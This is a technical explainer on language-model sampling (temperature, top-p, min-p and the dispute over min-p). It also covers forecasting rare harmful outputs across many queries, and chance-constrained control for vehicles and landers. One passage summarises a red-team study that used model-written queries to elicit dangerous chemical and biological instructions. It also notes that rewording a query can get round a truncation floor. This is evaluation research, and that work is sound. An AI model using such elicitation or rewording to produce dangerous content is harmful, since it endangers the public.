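How much harm the tail does depends on the *temperature*, a setting $T$ that makes the draw more or less random. It changes each probability $p_i$ to

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature of 1 changes nothing, a lower one favors the likeliest tokens, and a higher one moves probability into the tail. At a temperature of 2, the six tokens from the earlier example have probabilities of about 33%, 21%, 18%, 15%, 9% and 5%. Top-p at 0.9 now keeps five tokens instead of four, and min-p at 0.1 and the 2% floor both keep all six. Most of the cutoffs therefore loosen just as the tail becomes more dangerous. (Software can avoid this by truncating first and applying the temperature afterwards.)

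*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) tested thirteen open models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters on school math problems from GSM8K and harder multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. Each model ran at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Common defaults are between 0.6 and 1.0, so 1.3 is higher than most users would set.

Without truncation, six of the models lost between 17 and 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, while the other seven lost at most 10. The six models more often failed to state an answer or rambled until they reached the length limit, but they didn't give more wrong answers.

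Truncation recovered most of this loss. La Rosa compared several truncation rules on four of the fragile models, and every rule improved accuracy at a temperature of 1.3. The best rule for each model and test brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at 0.7. But on six of the robust models, no rule clearly improved on plain sampling at 0.7 or 1.0. The largest gain was 3.3 points, which could be due to chance, though with only 50 questions per test, the true gain could be as large as 9 points.

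On tasks with a single correct answer, truncation makes little difference to a model that is stable at the chosen temperature, and lowering the temperature of a fragile model works about as well as truncation. La Rosa didn't test open-ended writing, where a user may want a high temperature for variety, or models that reason at length before answering.

The usual rules also fail at extreme temperatures. *Min-k Sampling* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy with top-k, top-p and min-p fell to nearly zero at a temperature of 10. The paper's own rule largely avoided this loss. It is based on a sharp drop in the model's raw scores before temperature is applied, so it keeps the same tokens at any temperature.

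Truncation also helps when a program generates several answers and takes a majority vote. In *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026) treat the possible texts as a search tree. Usually only a few tokens survive truncation at each step, so a program can systematically follow different branches instead of drawing the same answer repeatedly. For a small model using epsilon sampling, this raised GSM8K accuracy from 26.8% to 34.6% with two answers per question, and from 40.9% to 44.1% with eight.

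### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues claim that min-p improves the quality and variety of text, especially at high temperatures. The table shows their GSM8K results for Mistral 7B, another small open model.

| Temperature | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 29.6% | 17.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Top-p | 36.1% | 27.7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Min-p | 35.2% | 30.9% | 18.4% | 6.2% |

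Min-p is clearly better at a temperature of 1.5. But a user who only wants correct answers would choose 0.7, where min-p and top-p score about the same, and almost twice as high as min-p does at 1.5. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, min-p scored 24.6% and top-p 0.5% at a temperature of 3. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. Min-p evidently kept the model giving valid answers, but they were no more accurate than guesses.

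*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) reanalyzed the evidence, including the original human evaluation, in which 54 people rated stories for quality and variety. It found that the first version of Nguyen and colleagues' paper had left out the ratings for sampling without truncation, a third of the data. They later restored these ratings.

The critics ran 12 tests comparing min-p with top-p and with plain sampling at three temperatures, using the settings meant to give high variety. Min-p was significantly better in five, but with so many tests, some are likely to look significant by chance. The critics therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% chance of a false positive equally among the tests, much as a planner might divide its risk budget equally among time steps. After the correction, only min-p's higher quality rating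 than plain sampling at a temperature of 3 remained significant.

They also reran GSM8K on nine models, using 31 temperatures and six settings for each truncation rule. A rule tested at more settings has more chances of a high score, so they compared the best results from equal numbers of settings. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the other rules. After they corrected the format of the questions, it scored higher for only 2 of 12 models.

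Nguyen and colleagues defend comparing rules at a fixed temperature because users often choose one in advance. They also ran a second human study, which they say supports their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p again did better only under conditions where its own scores were below its best. They concede that the data weakly suggest a benefit at high temperatures.

La Rosa's results largely reconcile the two sides. Min-p's gains at high temperatures are real, but they mostly recover accuracy lost by raising the temperature. The evidence doesn't support a general claim that min-p is better. Min-p may still offer a better balance when a user wants variety, since Nguyen and colleagues found this advantage on GSM8K with 20 settings per rule, but only for one model.

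### Rare outputs over billions of queries

An output doesn't have to be likely to appear eventually. Suppose each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer. A test with 1,000 queries will miss it 99.9% of the time, but a billion queries will produce about 1,000 such answers. (A later section covers how small risks add up in physical systems.)

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict such outputs from a small test. The method uses a query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model responds to it with the unwanted behavior. For a specific output, multiplying the probabilities of the output's tokens gives this probability exactly, even if the output never appears during testing.

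Queries differ greatly, and much of the risk comes from the worst ones. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that for large $n$ it approximately follows

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-\beta},$$

where $C$ and $\beta$ are constants that they estimate from the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose $Q$ is one in a million for $n=100$ and one in 10,000 for $n=1{,}000$. The tenfold increase in $n$ has reduced $-\ln Q$ by a third. If it falls by a third each time, $Q$ will be about 1 in 460 for $n=10{,}000$ and 1 in 60 for $n=100{,}000$. A few queries at that scale would be thousands of times more dangerous than any in the first hundred.

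In their main tests, Jones and colleagues used queries that a language model had written to elicit instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used a sample of 900 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the sample sizes and models they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. Their method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries' scores.

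They also forecast the *aggregate risk*, the probability that at least one of $n$ queries produces the output when the model answers each once. If $p_i$ is the elicitation probability of query $i$, this is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

The probability of at least one failure across many queries can be high even if the probability of failure on each query, $p_i$, is low. Forecasts of this risk assume that later queries resemble the test queries, which may not hold if users change their behavior or attackers adapt. The largest tests also involved far fewer queries than the billions a popular model may receive.

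Truncation can make some rare outputs impossible. If a dangerous answer to a particular query depends on one token with a probability of 0.001%, a floor of 0.03% removes that token and the answer with it. But rewording the query may raise the token's probability above the floor.

Truncation also can't remove an output that is rare only because it combines many fairly ordinary choices. Ten tokens with a probability of 20% each have a joint probability of about one in ten million. Top-k with $k=10$, top-p at 0.9, min-p at 0.1 and all the floors discussed here would keep every one of those tokens. Truncation makes the sequence more likely, because it scales up the probabilities of the tokens that remain. If it removes 10% of the probability at each step, the sequence becomes almost three times as likely, and a billion queries would produce it nearly 300 times instead of about 100.

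Other outputs are rare because the queries that trigger them are rare. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied small models that always choose the most likely token, which is the strictest truncation possible. They drew about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and type of input, and selected tokens that the model chose at rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. Truncation can't prevent these outputs, because each is the most likely token for the inputs that trigger it.

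Changing the temperature or cutoff can make one dangerous output impossible and another more likely, so safety results at one decoding setting may not hold at another. Jones and colleagues measured aggregate risk at a temperature of 1, so a developer who uses a different setting would need to recalculate the elicitation probabilities.

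## How stable are decisions close to the threshold?

With a limit of 1%, a planner accepts a plan with a collision probability of 0.99% and rejects one with 1.01%, however much better the riskier plan is in other ways. Few planners can measure such a small difference, because even an estimate from 100,000 simulated runs has a typical error of about 0.03 percentage points. How much this matters depends on the alternative plan, which may be almost the same trip or a completely different one.

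### When does a small change in the limit change the plan?

When a vehicle only has to stay clear of one wall, its planned path is not very sensitive to the limit on collision probability. If the vehicle's position error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, raising the limit from 0.99% to 1.01% lets the path move less than a millimeter closer to the wall.

Convex problems in general behave this way. Suppose a limit of 1% permits one plan and a limit of 2% permits another. Averaging the two gives a plan that satisfies a limit of 1.5% and has a cost no higher than the average of theirs. The lowest possible cost therefore falls without jumps as the limit rises. The only exception is the strictest limit that any plan can satisfy, because no solution exists below it. *On Solving Chance-Constrained Models with Gaussian Mixture Distribution* (2025) proves a similar continuity result,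 under certain assumptions, for uncertain quantities that follow a mixture of normal distributions.

When there are obstacles, however, a small change in the risk limit can change the plan abruptly. Suppose a gap leaves the same vehicle 0.25 m of clearance on each side. Even a perfectly centered path has a 1.24% chance of hitting one side or the other at the narrowest point. Raising the limit from 1.23% to 1.25% therefore lets the planner take the gap instead of the detour. If the path cost is 1.2 through the gap and 3.6 by the detour, roughly as in the room crossing described earlier, this change cuts the cost by two-thirds.

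The route can also change without a jump in cost. If the limit permits both routes, loosening it may reduce the cost of one faster than the other. The planner switches routes when the two costs are equal, so a small error in the limit near that point has little effect on cost, even though it can send the vehicle along the other route.

Tian and Royset (2025), in *Approximating Rockafellians Mitigate Distributional Perturbations*, warn that small errors in the assumed probabilities can have disproportionate effects. In one of their examples, an event must have a probability of at least 50%, and its true probability is exactly 50% whatever the plan. The best plan has an objective value of zero, but if the estimated probability is even slightly below 50%, no plan satisfies the requirement. In another example, more data doesn't help. A certain average must equal zero, and the true average does,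 but the average of a random sample almost never does, so the planner almost never finds a solution, however many samples it draws.

Both examples are extreme because they leave no slack. A problem is usually more stable if it still has a solution close to the original one when its requirements are made slightly stricter.

### Switching between routes

A controller that replans before every command faces the same choice many times, with a new risk estimate each time. Suppose the true risk of the gap is 0.9%, just under the 1% limit, and the controller estimates it from 1,000 simulated runs. On average nine runs end in a collision, but in 29% of replans at least 11 do, which puts the estimate above 1%, and the controller chooses the detour.

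If the estimates are independent, consecutive replans produce different routes 41% of the time. A robot that replans 20 times a second would change routes about eight times a second until it was too far along one to turn back.

| Simulated runs per estimate | Chance of rejecting a route with a true risk of 0.9% | Chance of accepting a route with a true risk of 1.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29% | 46% |
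| 10,000 | 13% | 18% |
| 100,000 | 0.05% | 0.1% |

Replanning also gives a slightly too risky route several chances to pass. If the true risk is 1.1% and the robot enters the gap as soon as one estimate permits it, it will enter within five replans 95% of the time. The harm is small here because the risk is only 0.1 percentage points above the limit, but the robot doesn't enforce the limit its designer chose.

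Using the same random numbers for every estimate would stop the switching as long as the scene stayed the same. It wouldn't make the estimate more accurate, so the robot would still have a 29% chance of rejecting the gap, and if it rejected the gap once, it would do so every time.

Robots in crowds have many more routes to switch between. A robot that can pass each of 12 pedestrians on the left or right has up to 4,096 combinations. *Topology-Driven Parallel Trajectory Optimization in Dynamic Environments* (2024) describes a planner that optimizes several of these in parallel and multiplies the cost of the one that matches its previous plan by a factor between 0 and 1. In simulations, a factor of 0, which forces the robot to keep its previous choice whenever possible, made trips longer. With a factor of 1, which leaves the cost unchanged, the robot switched back and forth between routes and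 the planner more often failed to find any permitted plan. The final version used 0.75, so the robot changes routes only if the new one's cost is more than 25% lower. *SHINE* (2024), which is also about navigation in crowds, uses a similar reduction.

Too large a discount would prevent useful switches. *Online Motion Planning Over Multiple Homotopy Classes with Gaussian Process Inference* (2019) tested a planner with an obstacle that moved back and forth in front of a passage with two entrances, blocking one at a time. The planner switched routes once or twice per trip on average and always reached the goal, and switching early shortened the trip.

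These studies are about routes that differ in cost. Few studies seem to have directly measured how often a noisy risk estimate near a limit makes a planner switch. Discounting the current route's cost wouldn't prevent this switching, because an estimate above 1% rules the route out whatever its cost. The planner would need a second, looser limit for the route it is already on. If it abandoned the gap only when the estimate exceeded 1.5%, it would do so in about 2% of replans instead of 29%. However, it would then usually stay on the route even if the true risk rose to 1.2%.

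### When no plan satisfies the limit

A gust of wind or an unexpected turn by another driver can leave a vehicle in a position where every plan exceeds the limit. The optimization problem is then *infeasible*, so the solver returns no command, but the vehicle keeps moving and the controller must still act.

Small disturbances can also make the problem infeasible, because uncorrected errors accumulate over the prediction. Suppose each step adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and the vehicle has 0.5 m to spare on each side of its lane. With a limit of 1% for each side at each step, the required margin is 0.47 m at the fourth step and 0.52 m at the fifth. A controller that plans five or more steps ahead therefore has no permitted plan, even if the lane is empty and the vehicle is exactly in the middle.

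*Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (Xu, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested a chance-constrained MPC controller with a 1% limit at a simulated four-way intersection without traffic lights. The controller found no permitted plan in 14.2% of its planning cycles, and in 17.1% during left turns. When this happened, it fell back on the last command it had successfully computed.

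This controller collided in 10% of trials, compared with 36% for a controller that ignored uncertainty. But it reached the goal in only 58% of the collision-free trials, and the vehicle froze in the rest, so about half of all trials succeeded. Infeasibility and excess caution offset much of the safety benefit of the chance constraint.

Xu and colleagues avoid infeasibility by moving the risk calculation out of the optimization. Their system first estimates the probability of a collision if the other driver does what seems most likely. If the probability is above 1%, the system marks out a rectangle in its own lane that excludes the area the other car is expected to cross, and plans a path inside it. Because the rectangle is convex, a straight path to the target inside it always exists. In the simulations, the system had no collisions and always found a plan, taking 12.7 milliseconds on average.

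However, the system still has a cutoff, because it uses only the other driver's most likely intention. In one example, the other driver has a 79% chance of going straight, and the rectangle doesn't account for the remaining 21%. When two intentions are almost equally likely, a small change in the estimates could change the rectangle abruptly. Xu and colleagues reply that the other car's estimated position becomes more uncertain in such cases, which makes the system more cautious.

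### Proving that a plan will always exist

*Recursive feasibility* is the guarantee that if the controller finds a permitted plan now, it will find one at every later step. The usual proof relies on a *terminal set*, a group of states, such as standing still in an empty area, that the vehicle can remain in indefinitely without violating a constraint. The controller accepts only plans that end in this set. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (Liu, Ma and Chen, 2025) gives a short version of the proof.

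1. Suppose the controller has a permitted plan that ends in the terminal set.
2. It carries out the first command and drops it from the plan. The remaining steps still satisfy their constraints.
3. It adds a command at the end that keeps the vehicle in the terminal set. By definition, such a command exists.
4. The result is a permitted plan of the original length. The controller may find a better one, but it always has at least this one.

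The second step fails if a disturbance has moved the vehicle off its planned path. If disturbances have a maximum size, the designer can allow for them by tightening the constraints more for later steps. Suppose each disturbance moves the vehicle by at most 5 cm and nothing corrects it. The plan then needs 5 cm of extra room one step ahead, 10 cm two steps ahead, and so on. After one disturbance, a step that had 10 cm to spare has at least 5 cm left, which is all it needs now that it is only one step ahead. *Data-Driven Koopman MPC Using Mixed Stochastic-Deterministic Tubes* (Zhong, del Rio-Chanona and Petsagkourakis, 2025) tightens the constraints twice in this way, once for the chance constraint and again for recursive feasibility.

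This brings back some of the worst-case planning that chance constraints were meant to avoid. In the example, the extra margin is half a meter ten steps ahead. Liu and colleagues warn that overly large margins may leave no permitted region. If that happens, the controller never finds the first plan that the proof needs.

If disturbances have no maximum size, as with Gaussian noise, no finite margin is enough. According to *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints* (2018), it is then generally impossible to guarantee both recursive feasibility and constraint satisfaction at every moment. The paper lets the limit vary over time so that the controller can loosen it when necessary. *Learning-based Rigid Tube Model Predictive Control* (2023) provides a weaker guarantee, that a plan will exist at the next step with at least a stated probability.

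*Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback* (2018) presents another method, which provides recursive feasibility even with unbounded disturbances. The controller keeps track of an imaginary, undisturbed vehicle and applies the constraints only to that vehicle, so the same proof works as before. A feedback law steers the real vehicle towards the imaginary one, and the real vehicle's measured position affects only the cost that the controller minimizes.

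The real vehicle is still safe with the required probability if the margins are large enough. Vogel, Carron and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems*, calculate the margins from recorded disturbances, so that the difference between the real vehicle and its undisturbed copy stays within them for the whole trip with that probability. Liu and colleagues also apply their constraints to an undisturbed copy, and their formula implies that reducing the permitted risk from 1% to 0.01% enlarges the margin by at most about 41%.

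Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene (2025), in *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires*, object that these guarantees hold only when assessed from the start of the trip. A low probability of a flat tire doesn't help a driver who already has one. Similarly, the imaginary vehicle may have a permitted plan even when the real one is far outside the permitted region. They also point out that these methods are inconsistent, because they do not allow a start from a position with no permitted plan but continue if the vehicle reaches the same position later.

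Their own controller always starts from the measured state and, if no plan exists, enlarges the permitted region as little as possible. They tested it on a simple moving object whose position and velocity each had to stay between −40 and 40, with a permitted violation probability of 10%. The table compares it with a standard controller, which uses the previously predicted state when no permitted plan exists from the measured one. Each cost is the average of 1,000 simulations.

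| Starting position and velocity | Standard controller | Controller with enlarged limits |
|---|---|---|
| −30, 0 | 2,956 | 2,951 |
| −40, 37 | 11,085 | 8,584 |
| −40, 40 | No permitted plan | 9,999 |

The two controllers behave almost identically far from the boundary. Close to it, raising the initial velocity from 37 to 40 leaves the standard controller without a plan. The new controller has lower costs there at least partly because it was allowed to exceed the limit on its first command, while the standard controller was not. When Fiacchini and colleagues enforced that limit strictly, the average cost from the last starting point rose from 9,999 to 15,460, and the object spent the first four steps of all 1,000 simulations outside the controller's region of permitted states.

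A real motor can't exceed its maximum force, so the strict version is often more realistic. Karam, Tacchi-Bénard and Fiacchini (2026), in *A Stochastic Tube-Based MPC Framework with Hard Input Constraints*, prove recursive feasibility with strict limits on the commands and unbounded disturbances. However, their method requires a system that would settle without any control, which rules out the moving object in this test.

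### Backup plans and soft limits

The simplest response to infeasibility is a backup, such as braking or continuing with the previous plan, but the previous plan doesn't account for whatever has just gone wrong. *Topology-Driven Parallel Trajectory Optimization in Dynamic Environments* reports that a controller with a single plan often didn't recover from infeasibility fast enough to avoid oncoming pedestrians. Planning at least two different ways past people made it more likely that one of the plans was feasible.

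Some systems have no safe backup. *Low-Thrust Under-Actuated Satellite Formation Guidance and Control Strategies* (2024) describes satellites that have weak thrusters and must stay a minimum distance apart. If two are already too close, they may be unable to separate before the next time step, in which case every possible plan violates the constraint. The controller therefore uses *soft constraints*, which it can violate at a penalty.

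A soft constraint adds a *slack variable*, $s \ge 0$, which measures how far a plan goes beyond the limit. If $g(x) \le b$ is the original constraint on a plan $x$ with cost $J(x)$, the controller solves

$$\min_{x,\,s}\; J(x) + \rho s \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x) \le b + s,\quad s \ge 0,$$

where $\rho$ is the penalty for each unit of violation. *Semi-Infinite Programming for Collision-Avoidance in Optimal and Model Predictive Control* (2025) explains that if the penalty is large enough, the result is the same as with a hard constraint whenever a permitted plan exists. If none exists, the controller picks a plan that minimizes the violation. For example, if passing a wall 1 cm closer saves 0.5 units of fuel, a penalty of more than 0.5 units per centimeter removes the incentive to do so.

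A penalty on the square of the violation, by contrast, is almost zero for very small violations. With a penalty of $10s^2$ in the same example, the optimal plan goes 0.025 cm beyond the limit even when a plan within the limit exists. *Distributed Motion Planning for Multi-Robot Systems under Topological Constraints* (2026) uses squared penalties in experiments with real robots, where modeling errors and noise could otherwise leave no feasible plan. The robots keep a slightly larger safety distance to compensate for small violations, and their planned paths were free of collisions.

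Penalties can also remove the jump in cost at the limit. Suppose the controller has a soft limit of 1% and adds 5 units of cost for each percentage point of risk above it. The gap with a risk of 1.24% then costs $1.2 + 0.24 \times 5 = 2.4$, which is still less than the detour's 3.6. If an obstacle slowly narrows the gap, the gap's cost rises steadily and reaches 3.6 when the risk is 1.48%, so the controller changes routes when the two cost the same. A noisy estimate can still make it switch back and forth near that point, but neither route is much worse than the other.

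The drawback of a penalty is that 1% is no longer a firm limit. A penalty large enough to rule out the gap at a risk of 1.01% would have to exceed 240 units per percentage point, and would bring back a nearly vertical jump. Tian and Royset prove a form of stability for penalized versions of chance-constrained problems. As the assumed probabilities approach the true ones, the penalized solutions approach the true solution, provided the penalty grows slowly enough relative to how fast the error shrinks.

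A planner can also minimize the collision risk instead of limiting it, as in *MMD-OPT* (2024), a method for autonomous driving. This avoids having no feasible plan when the limit is too low, but the user can no longer specify how much risk is acceptable.

*Topology-Driven Parallel Trajectory Optimization in Dynamic Environments* compared a widely used planner that has soft collision constraints with a new planner that has hard constraints and several parallel plans. The two were about equally safe in a simulated corridor with 12 pedestrians. Over 200 trials, the planner with soft constraints avoided collisions in 92% of trials and the new planner in 93%. But the planner with soft constraints took 14.9 seconds on average instead of 13.6, its times varied more than twice as much, and it sometimes reversed. The planners also differ in other ways, so soft constraints may not be the only reason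 for the delays.

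## Do small permitted risks add up over a long mission?

A vehicle with a 0.1% risk of collision at each of 1,000 independent steps has a 63% chance of at least one collision, since $1 - 0.999^{1000} = 0.632$. If the total risk must stay within 1%, splitting it equally allows only 0.001% per step.

Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, object that on long missions this nearly turns the limits into hard constraints. How much the safety margin must grow depends on what the designer knows about the errors. If they are known to be Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, reducing the limit per step from 0.1% to 0.001% raises the margin from 0.31 m to 0.43 m. If the designer knows only the mean and standard deviation and uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, the margin rises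 from 3.2 m to 32 m.

### Which kind of limit fits the harm?

A limit on the chance of violation at each step also limits the average number of violations over a mission. If the chance is 0.1% per step, 1,000 steps have one violation on average, whether or not the errors are independent. A per-step limit suits harms that are minor and can recur. For example, *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback* describes a heating controller that must keep four rooms between 20 and 23.5 °C with a probability of at least 90% at each time step.

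A limit per mission makes more sense if the first violation ends the mission. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of NASA's Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Before each spacecraft entered the atmosphere, ground operators checked whether the probability of a safe landing was above a threshold, 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity, to decide whether to correct its course. Kelly (2024) applies a chance constraint to a solar-powered rover's whole mission near the Moon's south pole, where random faults can delay the rover while the sunlight changes.

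A 1,000-step mission with a 0.1% chance of violation at each step averages one violation, but the chance of at least one violation depends on how errors are related across steps. If the steps are independent, the chance is 63%. If errors persist for ten steps at a time, so that the mission has 100 independent blocks, it is 9.5%. If an error lasts the whole mission, it is 0.1%, but a mission with that error violates the limit at all 1,000 steps. In the worst case, every mission has exactly one violation, so the chance is 100%.

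For missions with no fixed end, *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints* limits a weighted sum of violation probabilities, with less weight on later steps. If the weight starts at 1 and falls by 1% per step, and the sum may not exceed 0.1, the constraint permits a 0.1% risk at every step forever. If violations at different steps are independent, the chance of at least one still approaches 100% as the mission continues.

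### What replanning removes

Controllers usually violate constraints less often than the sum of their predicted risks suggests, because they replan before a predicted violation would occur. Suppose a vehicle is ten steps from a narrow point, and each step adds an independent position error with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. To limit the predicted risk there to 1%, the plan needs a clearance of 0.74 m. If the vehicle measures its position on the way and keeps steering toward the planned position, only the last step's error remains, and a collision is practically impossible.

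A controller that minimizes cost may give up some of this safety. As its uncertainty shrinks, it can move closer to the wall, until at the last step its clearance is 0.23 m and it accepts the full 1% risk. Replanning therefore reduces the risks predicted for later steps, but not the risk the controller accepts at the next step. It would not help a robot that followed a wall at the minimum margin for 1,000 steps.

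### Fixing the limit at the start or renewing it

Suppose a vehicle has to pass two obstacles, with a limit of 10% on the collision risk for the whole trip. At each obstacle it can take a gap with a 10% risk or a safe detour that uses more fuel. The limit permits taking the first gap and then the detour. But if the controller resets the limit to 10% once the vehicle is through the first gap, the vehicle can take the second gap too. The total risk is then 19%, and with ten such obstacles it would be 65%.

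A limit fixed at the start prevents this, because the first gap uses up the whole budget. However, it can also let the planner accept a high risk after an unlucky event. Suppose another trip is safe unless a gust pushes the vehicle off course at the first step, which has a 10% chance of happening. At the second step, driving on after a gust leads to a collision 80% of the time, while stopping is safe but costs 5 units. A plan that always drives on has a total risk of $0.10 \times 0.80 = 8\%$. This is within the 10% limit, so the planner saves the 5 units by never stopping, even after a gust, when the vehicle faces an 80% risk that it could avoid. If the 10% limit were renewed at the second step, the vehicle would have to stop after a gust.

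A plan is *time-consistent* if a planner that applies the same rule later has no reason to abandon it. Neither plan is time-consistent. In the trip with two gaps, the renewed limit permits an option with a better objective value than the planned detour. In the trip with the gust, it forbids driving on as planned.

Wang and Gros show that the safety of the remaining mission stays constant only on average. The plan that always drives on is 92% safe at the start. After the first step, it is 100% safe if there was no gust and 20% safe if there was, and the probability-weighted average is still 92%.

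They use this to let a controller replan without exceeding the mission limit. At step $k$, the new plan must be at least $\gamma_k$ times as safe for the rest of the mission as the old plan would be from the same state, where $\gamma_k$ is at most 1. If the first plan is safe with probability $S_0$, then

$$\Pr[\text{whole mission safe}] \ge S_0\,\gamma_1\gamma_2\cdots\gamma_{N-1}.$$

For example, if the first plan is 95% safe and the mission requires 90%, a ten-step mission can use $\gamma_k = 0.994$ for each of its nine replans. The controller always has a permitted plan because it can keep the old one. In the trip with two gaps, the first plan only just meets the safety requirement, so $\gamma_1$ has to be 1 and the rule forbids replacing the safe detour with the second gap. The rule still allows the vehicle to drive on after a gust, because the old plan was only 20% safe from that point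 and driving on is at least as safe.

### Indirect feedback

Indirect-feedback MPC, the method described earlier in which the constraints apply to an imaginary, undisturbed vehicle, fixes its limits at the start. If $z(k)$ is the state of the undisturbed vehicle and $e(k)$ the real vehicle's deviation from it, then

$$x(k) = z(k) + e(k), \qquad e(k+1) = (A+BK)\,e(k) + w(k),$$

where $A$ and $B$ describe how the vehicle moves, $K$ is the feedback law and $w(k)$ is the disturbance. The controller's plan doesn't appear in the equation for the deviation. Replanning therefore can't change how likely a deviation of a given size is, as seen from the start, and the designer can calculate all the margins in advance.

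This guarantees that the probability of a violation at any given step, as calculated at the start, is within the limit. The probability of at least one violation over 1,000 steps can still be large unless the designer chooses margins that cover all the steps jointly.

The original paper compared this controller with a direct-feedback one, which plans from the measured state whenever a permitted plan exists from there. In the test, a moving object's speed had to stay below 3 with at least 80% probability at each step. Each controller ran 1,000 times for 100 steps, first with a correct model and then with a motor only a fifth as strong as the model assumed. The violation rates in the table are the highest at any single step.

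| Controller | Cost, correct model | Violation rate | Cost, weak motor | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect feedback | 7.76 | 8.0% | 91.2 | 19.8% |
| Direct feedback | 7.71 | 6.9% | 145.7 | 11.0% |
| Indirect feedback with a soft limit | Not reported | Not reported | 116.9 | 11.3% |

With a correct model, the two main controllers performed about equally well, although the guarantee for direct feedback requires stronger assumptions about the disturbances. With the weak motor, indirect feedback performed better on the control objective but violated constraints nearly twice as often, because the measured state affected only its objective and not its constraints. A soft limit on the real object's predicted state removed most of this difference.

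Teutsch and Leibold (2026) combine the two approaches in *Stochastic Data-driven Predictive Control of Linear Systems with Sub-Gaussian Disturbances*. Their limits apply from the most recent measured state for which the controller found a permitted plan. After the gust in the earlier example, a permitted plan exists, so such a controller would stop.

*LQG for Constrained Linear Systems* (2022) extends the guarantee of indirect feedback to controllers that can only estimate the system's state from noisy measurements. *Closed-loop analysis of linear stochastic MPC with risk-averse constraints* (Schießl, Ou and colleagues, 2026) extends it to limits that also depend on how severe the violations are. One example is a limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in, say, the worst 5% of cases.

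### Dynamic programming with a mission limit

*Dynamic programming* works backward from the end of a mission. For every possible state at every step, it chooses the command with the lowest sum of immediate cost and average later cost. Even a spacecraft with a slow computer can use the resulting table of commands.

This method evaluates each branch separately, which doesn't work for a hard limit on the whole mission. Wang and Gros (2022), in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, explain why by treating the limit as a penalty that is zero if the mission's risk is within the limit and infinite otherwise. With a 10% limit, always driving on has an 8% risk from the start and so incurs no penalty, but after a gust the risk is 80% and the penalty is infinite. A fixed penalty of $\lambda$ per collision can be evaluated branch by branch. The expected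 penalty is $0.8\lambda$ after a gust, and a gust has a 10% chance, so the expected penalty from the start is $0.08\lambda$, which is $\lambda$ times the total risk.

Wang and Gros prove that dynamic programming can find the exact solution if the state also includes a function describing how likely the vehicle is to have reached each position safely. Adding this function makes the calculation much harder, and they illustrate the method only with a two-step toy problem.

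Ono and colleagues use the simpler penalty and search for a value that satisfies the mission limit.

1. Choose a penalty $\lambda$ for each step at which the vehicle violates its constraints.
2. Find the best policy with ordinary dynamic programming.
3. Calculate the expected number of violations under this policy. By Boole's inequality, the probability of at least one violation can't be higher.
4. Raise $\lambda$ if this number exceeds the limit, lower it if there is room to spare, and repeat.

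The search typically takes 10 to 30 rounds. It applies the same penalty in every branch, which can prevent the neglect after a gust. With a limit of 5%, driving on is too risky, so the search has to raise $\lambda$ above $5/0.8 = 6.25$, where stopping becomes the better choice. But with the original limit of 10%, driving on is allowed even without a penalty, so the algorithm sets $\lambda$ to zero and the vehicle still doesn't stop.

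Ono and colleagues tested their method on a 50-step path past obstacles, running 10,000 simulations for each limit on the probability of failure over the whole mission. With limits of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, the vehicle failed in 8.05%, 0.81% and 0.06% of simulations, so using Boole's inequality left little of the permitted risk unused.

They also simulated a Mars landing on a map of real terrain with four million one-meter cells. The lander could correct its course in three stages, each with a random error, and had to avoid rocks and steep slopes. The aim was to minimize how far the rover would then have to drive to its scientific targets.

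| Mission limit | Where the lander aims | Expected drive | Calculated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Near target D | 637.8 m | 0.990% |
| 0.1% | Near target E | 644.8 m | 0.016% |
| 0.01% | Near target E | 645.5 m | 0.0094% |

Making the landing a hundred times safer added less than 8 m to the expected drive. With a limit of 0.1%, the lander took only about a sixth of the allowed risk, because changing the penalty switched the best landing site directly from D to E, and no penalty value gave a risk between those of the two sites.

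In a simulated Moon landing with a 10% limit, the method also chose the flight path from Earth. Slower routes can arrive at a steeper angle, which shrinks the area where the lander might come down. With a flight of at most ten days, the steepest available angle was 40 degrees and the expected drive was 676.5 m.

### Adding up satellite encounters

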